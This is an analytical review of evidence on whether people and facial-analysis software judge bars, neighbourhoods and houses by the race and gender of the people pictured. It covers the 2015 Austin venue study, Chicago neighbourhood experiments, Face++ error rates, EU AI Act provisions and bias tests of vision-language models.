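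The study covers gender and objects, not race or restaurants, so it applies to LooksMapping only by analogy. It gives some support to critics who object that such judgements are demeaning, and less to those who expect brief exposure to them to spread prejudice. It also leaves out the most concrete harm in the case of restaurants, which is that a low score could cost an owner business even if nobody felt insulted or changed their mind about any group.

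### Law and company policy

The European Union's AI Act bans part of what Stark and Hutson want to abolish. Article 5 prohibits selling or using systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired sets of images, and some police work. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

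The list does not include gender, age, attractiveness, class or taste. A European LooksMapping would therefore probably escape this ban, though it might still break data protection law. A party app that estimated each guest's race, as the Austin researchers' software did, would probably be illegal. The wording fits such explicit estimates better than it fits a vision-language model, in which race may affect a score without anyone asking for it. The Act classes systems that sort people by other sensitive or protected characteristics as high-risk and allows them under conditions. Those conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

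American rules vary more by state. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their biometric data without permission, and forbids companies to profit from such data. In 2020, members of Washington State's House of Representatives proposed banning the use of software to infer character or protected status in places open to the public, including bars and cafés. Stark and Hutson recommend a ban of this kind.

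Companies restrict such judgements to different degrees. In 2020, Google stopped its Cloud Vision service from labelling people as men or women, on the grounds that appearance does not reveal gender, while Amazon's Rekognition was still doing so in April 2021, as Hanley and colleagues report. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services to classify people by personal traits or biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. Such rules do not make a model refuse every request. In 2026, Grandas and colleagues had no trouble getting four chatbots to rate portraits for attractiveness.

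Policies have even less effect on models that anyone can download. OpenAI released CLIP with a model card that described any deployed use, commercial or not, as out of scope, but Walz could still run the model on his own laptop.

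## Does the race or gender of the people shown change how people judge a place?

The 2015 evidence that people stereotype consists of correlations, such as those linking women and white faces with romantic places and Asian faces with "social" ones. Something else in the pictures may have influenced the raters. An experiment can rule this out by changing only the people in a picture and showing each rater a version chosen at random. If the ratings then differ by more than chance would produce, the people shown must be the cause.

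### The same street with different residents

The closest large-scale equivalent tested judgements of streets rather than bars. For *In the eye of the beholder*, Krysan, Farley and Couper (2008) showed videos of neighbourhoods to a random sample of adults in and around Chicago and Detroit during face-to-face interviews. Everyone saw the same neighbourhoods, which ranged from lower working class to upper class, and only the residents, played by actors, differed. Each respondent was randomly assigned to see white residents, Black residents or a mix of the two, and then judged housing costs, property upkeep, safety, likely changes in house values, and school quality.

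White respondents who saw white residents gave more positive ratings on four of these five points than white respondents who saw Black residents on the same streets. Ratings of the mixed version fell in between, as expected if race itself affected the answers.

Krysan and her colleagues designed the experiment to test the racial-proxy hypothesis, which holds that white Americans avoid Black neighbourhoods because of things that tend to go with race, such as poverty or crime, rather than because of race itself. Race and these other factors are hard to separate in real cities, but the videos showed identical houses, so the condition of the houses could not explain the difference.

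Respondents may still have been using race as a proxy, as the hypothesis holds, because a video of a street doesn't show how good the schools are. Someone who knows that schools in Black parts of Detroit have had less money may expect worse schools on seeing Black residents, without disliking them. Even so, race would have changed the judgement. The explanation is also less convincing for upkeep, which viewers could see for themselves. If two groups watch the same street and give different average ratings of how well its houses are kept, at least one group must be wrong.

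Another result suggests that stereotypes were involved. White respondents who endorsed negative stereotypes about Black people were more likely than others to give low ratings to neighbourhoods with Black residents. This part of the evidence is again correlational, since researchers cannot randomly assign people to hold stereotypes. A general dislike of Black people could lead someone both to endorse the stereotypes and to give the neighbourhoods low ratings.

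In *Does Race Matter in Neighborhood Preferences?* (2009), Krysan, Couper, Farley and Tyrone Forman report that white respondents found the all-white neighbourhoods most desirable, while Black respondents preferred the mixed ones. The residents' race had a smaller effect on Black respondents. An average over all raters can therefore hide that the same faces shift people's judgements in different directions.

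These were videos of actors on streets, not photographs of faces. Viewers could see the place, but the Austin raters could not, so race may have mattered more to the Austin raters. But the questions about neighbourhoods concerned money, safety and schools, which Americans have long associated with race. Questions about whether a bar is good for reading or dancing may not raise the same associations.

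### The same house with different sellers

UIC Today's *Studies examine racial bias in pollution* describes two smaller experiments from the psychologist Courtney Bonam's research that used still pictures. In one, a racially diverse group of 30 people from the San Francisco Bay Area evaluated a middle-class suburban house that they believed was for sale. They judged it more negatively when the sellers pictured with it were a Black family than when they were a white family.

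This is closer to the Austin task, since the raters saw a picture of people connected with a place and judged the place. But the experiment had only 30 participants. If half saw each family, it could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is very large for a study of this kind. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to exaggerate it, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

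The other experiment showed no family. Participants saw the same house and read that it stood in a mostly Black or a mostly white neighbourhood. Those who thought the neighbourhood was Black valued the house at $20,000 less and were less willing to buy it or live there. They also assumed that the area had worse services and amenities. They had therefore used race to infer facts about the surroundings that the picture left out, whereas the raters in Austin had to infer what an entire bar was like.

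In *Polluting Black Space*, Bonam, Bergsieker and Eberhardt argue from four studies that Americans stereotype Black places as well as Black people. Their participants thought of such places as poor, crime-ridden and dirty. A rater judging a bar from its visitors may therefore have no unfavourable view of any of the 25 people, but still have an unfavourable view of places where many of the customers are Black.

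### People who know the place

Research in Chicago suggests that these effects often persist even when people know a place well. *Neighborhood stigma and the perception of disorder* (Sampson and Raudenbush, 2005) summarises a study of how residents judge litter, graffiti, public drinking and other signs of disorder. According to the "broken windows" theory, such signs lead to crime if nobody deals with them. The theory rests on the assumption that residents see the disorder that is there.

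To test this assumption, the researchers needed a measure of disorder that did not depend on the residents. In 1995, observers drove slowly down every street in almost 500 small areas of the city, each with about 1,300 people. Video recorders filmed both sides of the street while the observers kept a log. The researchers also interviewed more than 3,500 residents, who rated each of six kinds of disorder as a big problem, somewhat of a problem or no problem in their neighbourhood. Figures on race, poverty and violent crime came from census and police records.

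Where observers recorded the same amount of disorder, residents reported more of a problem in neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino or poor inhabitants. On its own, recorded disorder accounted for 73% of the variation between neighbourhoods in how much disorder residents perceived. But when the researchers took the inhabitants' race and poverty into account, the link between recorded and perceived physical disorder disappeared, and the link for social disorder, such as public drinking, fell by half.

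Hostility to Black people cannot be the whole explanation, because Black residents, like other groups, reported more disorder as the Black share of the population rose. They did so even though they reported less disorder than white residents of the same small area. Sampson and Raudenbush think that stereotypes linking Black neighbourhoods with disorder are common enough to affect people of every race, including those who reject prejudice. The effect was strongest among Latinos. They reported about as much disorder as white residents in areas less than 25% Black, but significantly more than white residents in areas at least 75% Black. Many were recent immigrants, and they may have relied on race because they had less experience of the city.

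The study has a weakness that the video experiment avoids. Observers drove past in daytime, between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., and will have missed much of what residents see at night. An imperfect measure of disorder can make race look influential when it is not. Suppose residents perceive the true level of disorder perfectly and pay no attention to race. The true level has a correlation of 0.8 with the observers' record and 0.6 with the Black share of the population, perhaps because the city neglects Black areas. If the record's errors are unrelated to race, a regression that predicts residents' answers from both will give the record a weight of about 0.67 and the Black share a weight of about 0.28. The Black share gets this weight only because the observers missed some of the disorder.

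Sampson and Raudenbush anticipated part of this objection. They used a 2002 survey of 725 business, religious, police and other leaders who worked in these communities but lived elsewhere. The leaders' answers were related to the share of Black residents even after the researchers controlled for the recorded disorder and the disorder residents perceived. This weakens the objection, because the residents' answers should include most of what the observers missed, although they are an imperfect measure too.

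The Chicago results also add to the doubt about the on-the-spot ratings in Austin. If people who have lived on a street for years still judge it partly by the race of their neighbours, a rater who visits a bar briefly is probably subject to similar influences.

Sampson and Raudenbush add that such judgements can be self-fulfilling. If better-off residents treat a growing Black population as a sign of disorder and leave, investment leaves with them and the area declines. The stereotype then becomes more accurate, and race becomes a more valid cue to the state of the streets. A bar could change in the same way if customers who expected it to be rough stayed away.

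### What people notice in profile pictures

In all these studies the researchers chose to vary or measure race, but people looking at profile pictures could pay little attention to it. Connor et al. (2024) examined what people mention when nobody tells them what to look for. They collected 1,000 Facebook profile pictures of American adults and asked 2,188 people to describe the person in each picture they saw, using three words or hyphenated pairs of words. After cleaning the data, they had 311,370 descriptions. They used factor analysis to look for groups of words that people tend to apply to the same pictures.

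The analysis found 14 groups of words, 13 of which had a clear meaning. The first was gender, the second sociability, with words such as "happy" and "smiling", and the third age. Race (Black as opposed to white) came thirteenth. About four in five of the people pictured were white and fewer than one in ten were Black, so race could explain little of the variation across the whole set. Participants may also have thought it impolite to write down someone's race. Its low rank therefore does not mean that people hardly notice race. The other groups included stylishness, adventurousness and non-conformity, which people could easily use to guess where someone drinks.

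People evidently notice gender in such pictures without prompting, so they could use it when judging a bar, but this does not show that they do.

### Stereotypes and the pattern of impressions

A stereotype can affect the impression a face makes in two ways. It can raise or lower a rating directly, for example when a viewer thinks a face looks less friendly because the person is Black. It can also change what viewers infer from another feature. For example, a viewer who associates beauty with competence only in women will think a beautiful woman is competent but won't infer the same about a handsome man. Xie, Flake and colleagues (2021) looked for the second effect in *Facial Impressions Are Predicted by the Structure of Group Stereotypes*.

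The photographs showed 873 real people, who were white, Black or East Asian and about equally divided between men and women. All had neutral expressions and faced the camera against a plain background. The main analysis covers 290,641 ratings by 3,619 white participants. Each participant judged 60 to 90 faces on one of 14 traits, such as trustworthy, friendly, aggressive or attractive.

Another 252 white participants saw no faces and instead rated the six groups on the same traits. They answered questions about how, for example, "people in society see Black men". This wording gives people less reason to be polite, but it measures whether they know a stereotype, not whether they believe it.

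For each group of faces, Xie and colleagues made a table of the correlations between all 91 pairs of traits. The correlation between "youthful" and "competent" for Asian women is high if the Asian women who looked younger to raters also looked more competent. The researchers made six similar tables from participants' ratings of how society sees the groups. In these tables, a high correlation between the same two traits for Asian women means that participants who thought society sees Asian women as youthful also tended to think it sees them as competent.

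For each pair of traits in both sets of tables, the researchers subtracted the average over the six groups, leaving only the differences between groups. They then calculated the rank correlation between the remaining values in the two sets. Without the subtraction, the correlation would have shown little about stereotypes, because traits such as friendly and warm go together for every group in both faces and stereotypes, and such pairs would have produced a high correlation by themselves.

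An invented example with three pairs of traits and two groups shows how this works.

| Traits | Group | Correlation in face ratings | Difference from average | Correlation in stereotypes | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, competent | Women | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Attractive, competent | Men | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Strong, friendly | Women | 0.10 | +0.15 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
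| Strong, friendly | Men | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Youthful, healthy | Women | 0.45 | +0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Youthful, healthy | Men | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.50 | +0.15 |

Impressions of women's and men's faces differ in the same direction as the stereotypes for the first two pairs, and in the opposite direction for the third. The rank correlation between the two columns of differences is 0.37.

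The figure was 0.164 in the real data, with 546 values in each column, and 0.204 when 195 new white participants rated the groups. The second figure is not a fully independent check, because it uses the same face ratings as the first. Including participants of all races gave nearly identical results.

These correlations are small. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in one set of ranks that the other can account for, about 3% and 4%. There are several reasons to expect low correlations even if stereotypes matter. Subtracting the averages removes every association that people apply to all six groups, and the remaining differences are small and therefore noisy. The tables also measure slightly different things, since the face correlations describe differences between faces and the stereotype correlations describe differences between respondents. And the shape of a face surely affects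 the impression it makes more than the person's group does.

The study's second experiment tested individual differences. People may grow up with different stereotypes, so if stereotypes shape impressions, each person's impressions should follow their own associations. Each of 181 participants rated 30 faces of one gender, ten from each racial group, on six traits. They then answered questions such as how likely an aggressive Asian man is to be attractive, again according to the average person in North America.

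Participants' own answers predicted how the traits went together in their ratings of faces, for every group except Asian women. The answers explained 3.8% of the variation, but this probably understates the influence of stereotypes. The researchers had to estimate each correlation from only ten faces, which adds random variation that stereotypes can't explain. If someone's ratings of friendliness and attractiveness really correlate at 0.3, a sample of ten faces can easily give anything from −0.4 to 0.8.

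Xie and colleagues stress that their data do not establish causation. In the second experiment, participants judged the faces before answering the questions about stereotypes, so the faces may have influenced their answers. A stronger test would be to teach people a new association about a group and check whether their impressions of faces change.

If the effect is real, simple correlations in the Austin results would miss one way that gender affects the ratings. Smiling may make a bar seem friendlier when the smiling visitors are women than when they are men. Gender would then change the effect of smiling, even if the share of women had no overall correlation with the ratings. In the lens model, this would appear only as lower consistency in the judge's ratings.

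### Why so many studies used only white faces

The range of faces in Xie and colleagues' study is unusual. Cook and Over (2021), in *Why is the literature on first impressions so focused on White faces?*, point out that most research on the subject has shown participants only white faces, often without explanation. They criticize some of their own earlier work for this too.

Researchers sometimes leave race out of their studies on the grounds that it is a separate matter that would confuse the results. Cook and Over reply that the same reasoning would exclude gender. Viewers use skin tone and the shape of the features to tell whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, just as they use them to infer its race, and gender stereotypes are also strong. Yet researchers routinely mix men's and women's faces and treat masculine or feminine looks as part of what they are studying.

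Another defence is that people cannot properly judge faces of other races because they are worse at telling them apart. Cook and Over answer that first impressions seem to need only a rough look at a face. People with developmental prosopagnosia, a severe, lifelong difficulty in recognising faces, still form fairly typical impressions of character, and most people's difficulty with faces of other races is mild by comparison. Researchers can also no longer cite a shortage of suitable photographs, since several collections of diverse faces are now available.

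Cook and Over partly accept one defence of using only White faces, which is that race may attract so much attention in a mixed set that a subtle effect, such as that of the curve of the mouth, becomes hard to detect. But a researcher could avoid this by using only Black faces, or by showing each group separately. And if a cue stops mattering when the faces are diverse, it may not matter much in an everyday setting such as a café either.

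The omission makes some well-known results a poor guide to how people judge bars. A study of only white faces can find that smiles and eyebrows determine how trustworthy people look because race doesn't vary among the faces. The raters' own race also affects their judgements. In one study that Cook and Over cite, white Americans thought Black faces looked more dominant than white or Korean ones, while Black American and Korean participants thought Black faces looked less dominant.

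### Hosts' faces and the price of apartments

People choosing a place on Airbnb can see the host's face. Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of facial attractiveness and trustworthiness in online peer-to-peer markets*, analysed 1,020 New York apartments listed there in December 2015. They reasoned that if guests prefer certain hosts, those hosts can charge more for a similar apartment.

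More than 1,300 online participants rated the photographs, giving each about 26 ratings. Some judged how attractive or trustworthy the hosts looked, and others judged how attractive the apartments looked. Face++, the program that Redi and colleagues had used in Austin, estimated the hosts' race, age and smiles. The researchers then predicted the price from these ratings and estimates, along with the number of bedrooms, guests' reviews, the median local rent and other details of the listing.

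Black hosts charged about 10% less than white hosts for similar apartments, or roughly $13 a night at the median price of $128.50. There was no such gap for Asian hosts. The host's gender made no detectable difference to the price. Hosts who smiled more charged more. Hosts whom raters found unattractive charged less than average, but attractive hosts did not charge extra.

The race gap remained after Jaeger and colleagues controlled for attractiveness and smiling, so neither can explain it. Location is harder to rule out. The median rent for a whole postal district doesn't capture differences between streets, and if Black hosts more often live on the cheaper streets, their prices will be lower whatever guests think of their faces. Hosts also set their own prices, and some may ask for less because they expect discrimination.

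Even if guests are responsible, the price is not enough to tell what they are judging. A guest may find the apartment just as pleasant but not want to stay with a Black host, or may assume that a Black host's apartment is worse or the street less safe. Only the second is a judgement about the place. In this study, the people who rated the apartments' photographs did not see the hosts. Showing them the same living room beside different hosts' faces would have tested whether the face changes how the room looks to them.

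Jaeger and colleagues suggest that sites like Airbnb could show the host's photograph only when a guest sends an inquiry or completes a booking. Guests could still recognise the host at the door but could not choose an apartment based on the host's race.

### Women and romantic places

The experiments on streets and houses varied race, and the host's gender had no apparent effect on Airbnb prices. The most relevant evidence on the Austin raters' idea that women make a place romantic is correlational and comes from photographs of venues. Benkhedda and colleagues used Face++ to estimate the gender, age and race of the people in 45,848 pictures that customers had posted of 280 bars, cafés, clubs and restaurants in six cities. They compared the results with the ambiance ratings that Santani and Gatica-Perez had collected from pictures of the rooms.

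Places with a higher share of women among the faces tended to be rated as more romantic (a correlation of 0.20) and less loud (−0.25). Places with more younger adults tended to be rated as trendier, and those with more people aged 35 to 45 as more formal and upscale. The researchers reported only correlations of at least 0.2 in either direction that were very unlikely to be due to chance, and none with race met that standard. Only 5% of the faces were classified as Black, so a link with Black customers would be hard to find.

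The correlation of 0.20 describes cue validity, and suggests that rooms people find romantic have slightly more women in their customers' pictures. It adds little evidence that people judge places by the women in them, because most of the women Face++ counted were in photographs that the raters never saw.

Benkhedda and colleagues write that this confirms the 2015 Austin finding of more women in romantic places, but that finding was about guesses. The new result suggests that the expectation behind those guesses may contain a little truth, at least in these six cities. The correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in the ratings, and adding all the information about faces to a model that already used the objects in the pictures raised the share it could predict from 43% to 45%. Some of the link may also come from differences between the cities, if one of them has both more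 photographs of women and more romantic-looking restaurants.

An experiment on gender would have to show raters the same bar, or the same sheet of 25 visitors, with only the visitors' gender changed. Each woman would need to match the man she replaced in expression, age, race, clothing and lighting. Half the raters would see mostly women and half mostly men. If the two groups differed in how romantic they thought the bar was, that difference would be an effect of gender.

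## Did the 2015 algorithm avoid gender and race?

An experiment that changes only the visitors is easier to run on an algorithm than on people, because a researcher can give the algorithm as many altered versions of the same sheet as necessary. Redi and colleagues did not run one. In *Like Partying?*, they compiled a list of their algorithm's cues without examining the algorithm, and inferred from the list that it had avoided gender and race.

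### What the list of cues measures

The researchers tried to find the algorithm's cues by correlating the 129 features with the on-the-spot ratings. These correlations describe the bars and cafés of Austin, and they would be the same if nobody had trained an algorithm. In lens model terms, the study compares people's cue use with cue validity but does not include the algorithm's own cue use.

The list is still a rough guide to what the algorithm did, because the regression received the five features that correlated most strongly with each quality. But a feature can get a weight near zero if another carries the same information. The published table also names fewer than five features for most qualities, presumably because no others were statistically significant. For calm places it names only two, the visitors' age and how much they varied in whether their faces were centred. The other three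 features given to the regression for calm places are unknown and could have included gender or race.

Even at face value, the list shows that the algorithm used gender. A balanced mix of men and women is among the cues for places with attractive visitors, and a low share of men is among those for pretentious places. Age is listed for six of the 18 qualities, and race is not listed for any.

### Results to expect by chance

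With 49 places, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to pass the usual 5% test. Redi and colleagues ran 2,322 such tests on people's ratings and another 2,322 on the on-the-spot ratings. If no feature were related to any quality, about 116 tests in each set would still be expected to pass, and the researchers report no correction for this. Many features overlap, such as the brightness of the eyes, nose and mouth, so chance results would tend to cluster and look like a pattern.

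Counting the entries in the published table shows which findings stand out from this background. In the table below, we assume the researchers recorded an average and a standard deviation for each of their three racial categories.

| What the features describe | Tests in each set | Expected to pass by chance | Listed for people | Listed for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (share and variation, three categories) | 108 | 5.4 | 4 | 0 |
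| Share of women or men | 18 | 0.9 | 6 | 1 |
| Variation in gender | 18 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Average age | 18 | 0.9 | 2 | 6 |

The table lists only the strongest correlations, so more may have passed. Even so, people's use of gender stands out, with six qualities where chance would give about one. Some of these qualities overlap (a place that looks good for pick-ups probably also looks good for parties), so the six results are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be.

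Race does not stand out in people's ratings. Three of its four entries concern one quality, social places, and chance alone could easily produce that many. The evidence from Austin is therefore much weaker for stereotyping by race than for stereotyping by gender. The experiments with street videos are far better evidence that race affects judgements of places.

Chance can also hide real links. If the true correlation between a cue and a quality is 0.30, a sample of 49 places will show a significant result only a little more than half the time. If it is 0.20, as Benkhedda and colleagues found between women and romantic venues in six cities, the result will fall short of significance more than 70% of the time. A cue could therefore be listed for people but not for the algorithm because one correlation was 0.30 and the other 0.26. To show that people used gender more than its validity justified,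 the researchers would have needed to test the difference between the two correlations.

### Proxy cues

An algorithm without race on its list of cues can still judge places by race, through other cues that correlate with it. The strongest reason to suspect this comes from social places, where people's cues included how much the visitors varied in race, and the algorithm's included how much the visitors' faces varied in brightness. A group with both light-skinned and dark-skinned members will usually vary more in brightness, so the two cues may partly measure the same thing.

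*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) provides some support for this. In 1,204 well-lit portraits of politicians, skin types differed almost entirely in luminance, or brightness, rather than in colour. Profile pictures are less uniformly lit. *TrueSkin* (2025) gives examples of brown skin that looks dark because it is lit from behind, and of tan skin that looks pale because of reflections. The brightness of a face in a profile picture therefore depends on both skin and lighting, in unknown proportions.

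Other cues on the algorithm's list could be proxies too:

- The colour of the eyes, a cue for romantic places, is related to ancestry.
- Red, another cue for romantic places, could come partly from lipstick.
- Photo quality may depend on skin colour, since default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, as Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, point out.
- A lack of glasses, a cue for party and pick-up places, would be partly a cue to gender if women took their glasses off for photographs more often than men.

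The same problem affects the findings about people. Bright faces and white faces were both among the leading cues for romantic places. The respondents may have been reacting to skin colour, or they may have liked well-lit portraits, in which case race was a cue only because white faces are brighter.

Through a proxy, the algorithm's predictions could correlate with race even though it never used race as a feature. Suppose it gives equal weight to two unrelated cues for social places, the variation in facial brightness and the amount of white in the pictures, and that brightness variation has a correlation of 0.6 with racial mix while the amount of white has none. The predictions would then have a correlation of 0.6/√2, or about 0.42, with racial mix. That is well above 0.28, the threshold for putting race on people's list.

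The simplest check would be to correlate the algorithm's 49 predictions with the share of women and of each racial group, as the researchers did with people's ratings, but they do not report doing so. If the predictions followed race more closely than the on-the-spot ratings did, proxies would be a likely reason. The researchers could then remove the part of each cue that race could predict, retrain the regression and see how much its predictions changed, but they do not report this analysis either.

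Adding race and all its possible proxies to one large regression would be less useful. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) lists the conditions under which the weight on a feature measures its effect. The relationships must be close to linear, and the regression must include every relevant feature but leave out any that are affected by the one being measured. Including make-up, for example, would absorb part of the effect of gender. Forty-nine places are also far too few to estimate so many weights. Changing the faces and running the algorithm again would avoid these problems.

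### Was the algorithm more accurate?

The claim that people relied on stereotypes while the algorithm used better cues also holds only if the algorithm was more accurate for the qualities in question. To compare two correlations, statisticians usually convert each with Fisher's formula, z = ½ ln((1+r)/(1−r)), which makes the margin of error about the same for weak and strong correlations. With 49 places, the standard error of the difference between two independent correlations, once converted, is √(2/46), or about 0.21. A difference of about two standard errors is significant at the 5% level.

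| Quality | More accurate | Gap in accuracy | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Algorithm | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| Reading | People | 0.19 | 1.8 |
| Open-minded | People | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| Blue-collar | Algorithm | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| Social | Algorithm | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Romantic | Algorithm | 0.14 | 0.7 |

The gaps for social and romantic places could easily be due to chance. People used race as a cue only for these two qualities, so the results do not establish that using race made people less accurate than the algorithm. The gap for friendly places is large enough to pass the test on its own, but one such result among 18 comparisons is not surprising, and people used neither gender nor race as a cue for that quality. The calculation treats the two sets of guesses as unrelated. If they were similar, the gaps would be somewhat more reliable, especially for reading, where both people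 and the algorithm relied on glasses and age.

A more serious doubt about the algorithm's scores concerns how Redi and colleagues chose its five features. They tested the algorithm by leaving out one place at a time, but they do not say whether they chose the features again for each test. If they chose them once, using all 49 places, each place had already helped to select the features used to predict it.

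This could have inflated the scores greatly. If all 129 features were pure noise, unrelated to the ratings and to each other, the best five would still have correlations of about 0.30 to 0.41 with the ratings by chance. By a rough calculation, a regression on those five would reach an accuracy of about 0.5 in the leave-one-out test, although its true accuracy would be zero. Real features overlap, which reduces the problem. If the 129 features behaved like 40 separate ones, the figure would be about 0.36. The algorithm's reported average was 0.40, so if the researchers chose the features only once, most of that accuracy could be spurious. If they chose them again in each round of the test, noise would score around zero and the reported accuracy would be much more credible.

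The researchers describe the low prediction errors as mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1. If the ratings were spread evenly over that scale, guessing 0.5 for every place would give an error of 8.3%. Average ratings usually cluster more than that, which would make the error even lower. An error just under 10% is therefore no evidence that the algorithm had learned anything.

People's scores carry no such risk, because nobody fitted their guesses to the on-the-spot ratings.

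### How well the software read the faces

All the findings on gender and race depend on Face++, which found no face in 47% of the pictures. That left it with an average of about 13 faces per place, while the respondents saw all 25 pictures. Small groups are hard to measure with so few faces. If 8% of the visitors to every place were Asian, the software would find no Asian face in about a third of the places, and the differences it recorded between places would be due to chance.

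The software had only three racial categories, and it is also unclear which ones it assigned to the faces of Austin's large Hispanic population. Noise of this kind weakens correlations. If half of the variation in the recorded share of white visitors was error, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.25 and fail the test. This noise alone could explain why race is missing from the algorithm's list.

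Gender is easier for software to classify, but Buolamwini and Gebru also found large errors in gender classification. In 2017 they tested three companies' gender classifiers, including Face++, on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist provided the final labels for skin type. The table gives the percentage of each group that the software misclassified.

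| Group | Face++ | Microsoft | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 34.5 | 20.8 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 0.7 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 6.0 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 10.0 | 6.3 | 12.1 |

Redi and colleagues used an earlier version of Face++, on less formal pictures, so its error rates in Austin may have been quite different. With the 2017 rates, race would have affected the measurement of gender. In a bar where half the visitors were women, Face++ would have recorded about 47% women if all the visitors were light-skinned and about 33% if all were dark-skinned.

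### Why the software made these mistakes

Skin colour may not have caused the gap. *Gender Shades* cautions that darker skin may go with face shapes or styles of hair and dress that were less common in the training data. Image quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap persisted in the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and pose. In those portraits, Face++ misclassified 36% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned people.

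Muthukumar and colleagues, most of whom worked at IBM, tested the effect of skin colour by lightening or darkening the skin in similar portraits and leaving everything else unchanged. IBM's classifier had misclassified about 37 of 212 dark-skinned women as men. Lightening their skin corrected only five of these mistakes with one method and nine with a more realistic one. Darkening the skin of 296 light-skinned women produced no new mistakes with the first method and two with the second. The researchers concluded that skin type has a minimal effect. That is fair for the whole group, but the more realistic method did correct about a quarter of the mistakes.

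They then looked at hair. The classifier correctly classified 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. But when the researchers cropped out the hair and used other classifiers, the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women remained. They concluded that hair was not the main cause either. They suggested that the gap came from differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks, and that make-up was a strong sign of a female face.

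*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* reports a test on counterfactual faces instead. An image generator produced 1,000 sets of eight faces that differed in gender, skin tone and hair length but were otherwise as similar as possible. Human annotators then recorded how each face actually looked. Two classifiers that had shown the usual bias on real politicians showed no consistent effect of skin tone on these faces. Hair length, age, make-up and facial hair affected their errors, and they made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. The faces were not perfectly matched, since the generator sometimes added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, and earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman.

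Both studies found that skin tone by itself matters little, but they disagree about hair. The experiment with matched faces is more convincing about hair. A classifier given only cropped faces cannot use hair, so its mistakes cannot show what a classifier does with the whole picture. Neither study tested Face++.

If gender classifiers respond to make-up and hair, the "share of women" in Austin partly measured how conventionally feminine the visitors looked. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) reports that two open-source classifiers made far more mistakes with women whose pictures counted as unattractive than with attractive women. If Face++ did the same, it would have recorded too few women in places with plainer visitors. People would then have appeared to associate women with attractive visitors even if they had judged attractiveness without regard to gender.

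### Error rates since then

The companies reacted quickly to the 2017 results. By August 2018, Face++'s accuracy gap between its best- and worst-classified groups had fallen from about 34 percentage points to 3.6 on the same portraits. The improvement did not carry over fully to other pictures. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) found that Face++ was still nearly 10 percentage points less accurate for women than for men on photographs of cricketers from richer countries. In a small check in *New Job, New Gender?* (2024), ten students accepted Face++'s gender labels for all 54 photographs, but a system with a true error rate of about 5% could also get all 54 right. Microsoft's face service no longer offers gender recognition, according to *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025).

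Researchers who use free software today may still get errors at least as large as those of 2017. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three open-source classifiers on generated faces. DeepFace correctly classified only 32.5% of the Black women in one set and 58.5% in another. FairFace correctly classified at least 95.5% of the women in every racial group.

General-purpose models mostly identify gender accurately. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models on two sets of pictures. Seven of the eight scores were between 94% and 99%, but Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 48.8% on one set. On the other set, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right less often about women (94.2%) than about men (99.2%). *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) found gaps of about 1 to 3 points between women and men in three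 ordinary models. In three models of a newer type, which fill in an answer over several passes, the gaps were 10 to 23 points when the pictures showed little besides the face.

Race remains much harder to classify. The best model in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* agreed with human annotators on 69% of faces when choosing from seven categories. Some of the disagreement arises because the categories overlap in appearance. But one model labelled 63% of Latino faces East Asian. If the software in Austin made some mistakes of this kind, the "Asian" faces that people seemed to associate with social places may have included Hispanic visitors.

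### What survives of the claim

The data support the cautious claim that people may sometimes stereotype by gender. Gender correlates with people's ratings too often for chance to be a good explanation, although a proxy such as make-up or hair could be responsible. But Redi and colleagues go too far when they call people's stereotypes about race and gender unfounded, because the data do not rule out moderate links between the visitors' gender or race and the places themselves.

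Race was not among the strongest valid cues, which makes strong links between race and the character of these bars and cafés unlikely, at least for groups large enough for the software to count. A true correlation of 0.5 between a racial group's recorded share and a quality would have passed the test about 96% of the time, or about 70% of the time if measurement error had reduced it to 0.35. Most of the algorithm's lists also had room for another cue. Because the on-the-spot raters could see the customers, the same result suggests that race did not dominate their judgements either.

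## Does changing only the gender or race of a face change a model's answer?

Changing only the gender or race of a face changes the answers of most vision-language models tested this way. The size and direction of the effect depend on the model and the question, and a smile or different lighting can change answers about as much. Most of the evidence is about character, income and occupation, and only a little is about where people live or spend their time.

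### What ordinary photographs can show

The simplest test, comparing a model's average answers for photographs of many people in each group, can mislead because the groups' photographs usually differ in other ways too. Suppose a model scores smiling faces 0.010 higher on "friendly" than unsmiling ones and doesn't use gender. If 70% of the women and 50% of the men in the collection smile, the women's average will be 0.002 higher. With 1,785 photographs of each gender and a typical spread of 0.02 between photographs, that gap is about three standard errors, so it would look like gender bias even though the model uses only smiles.

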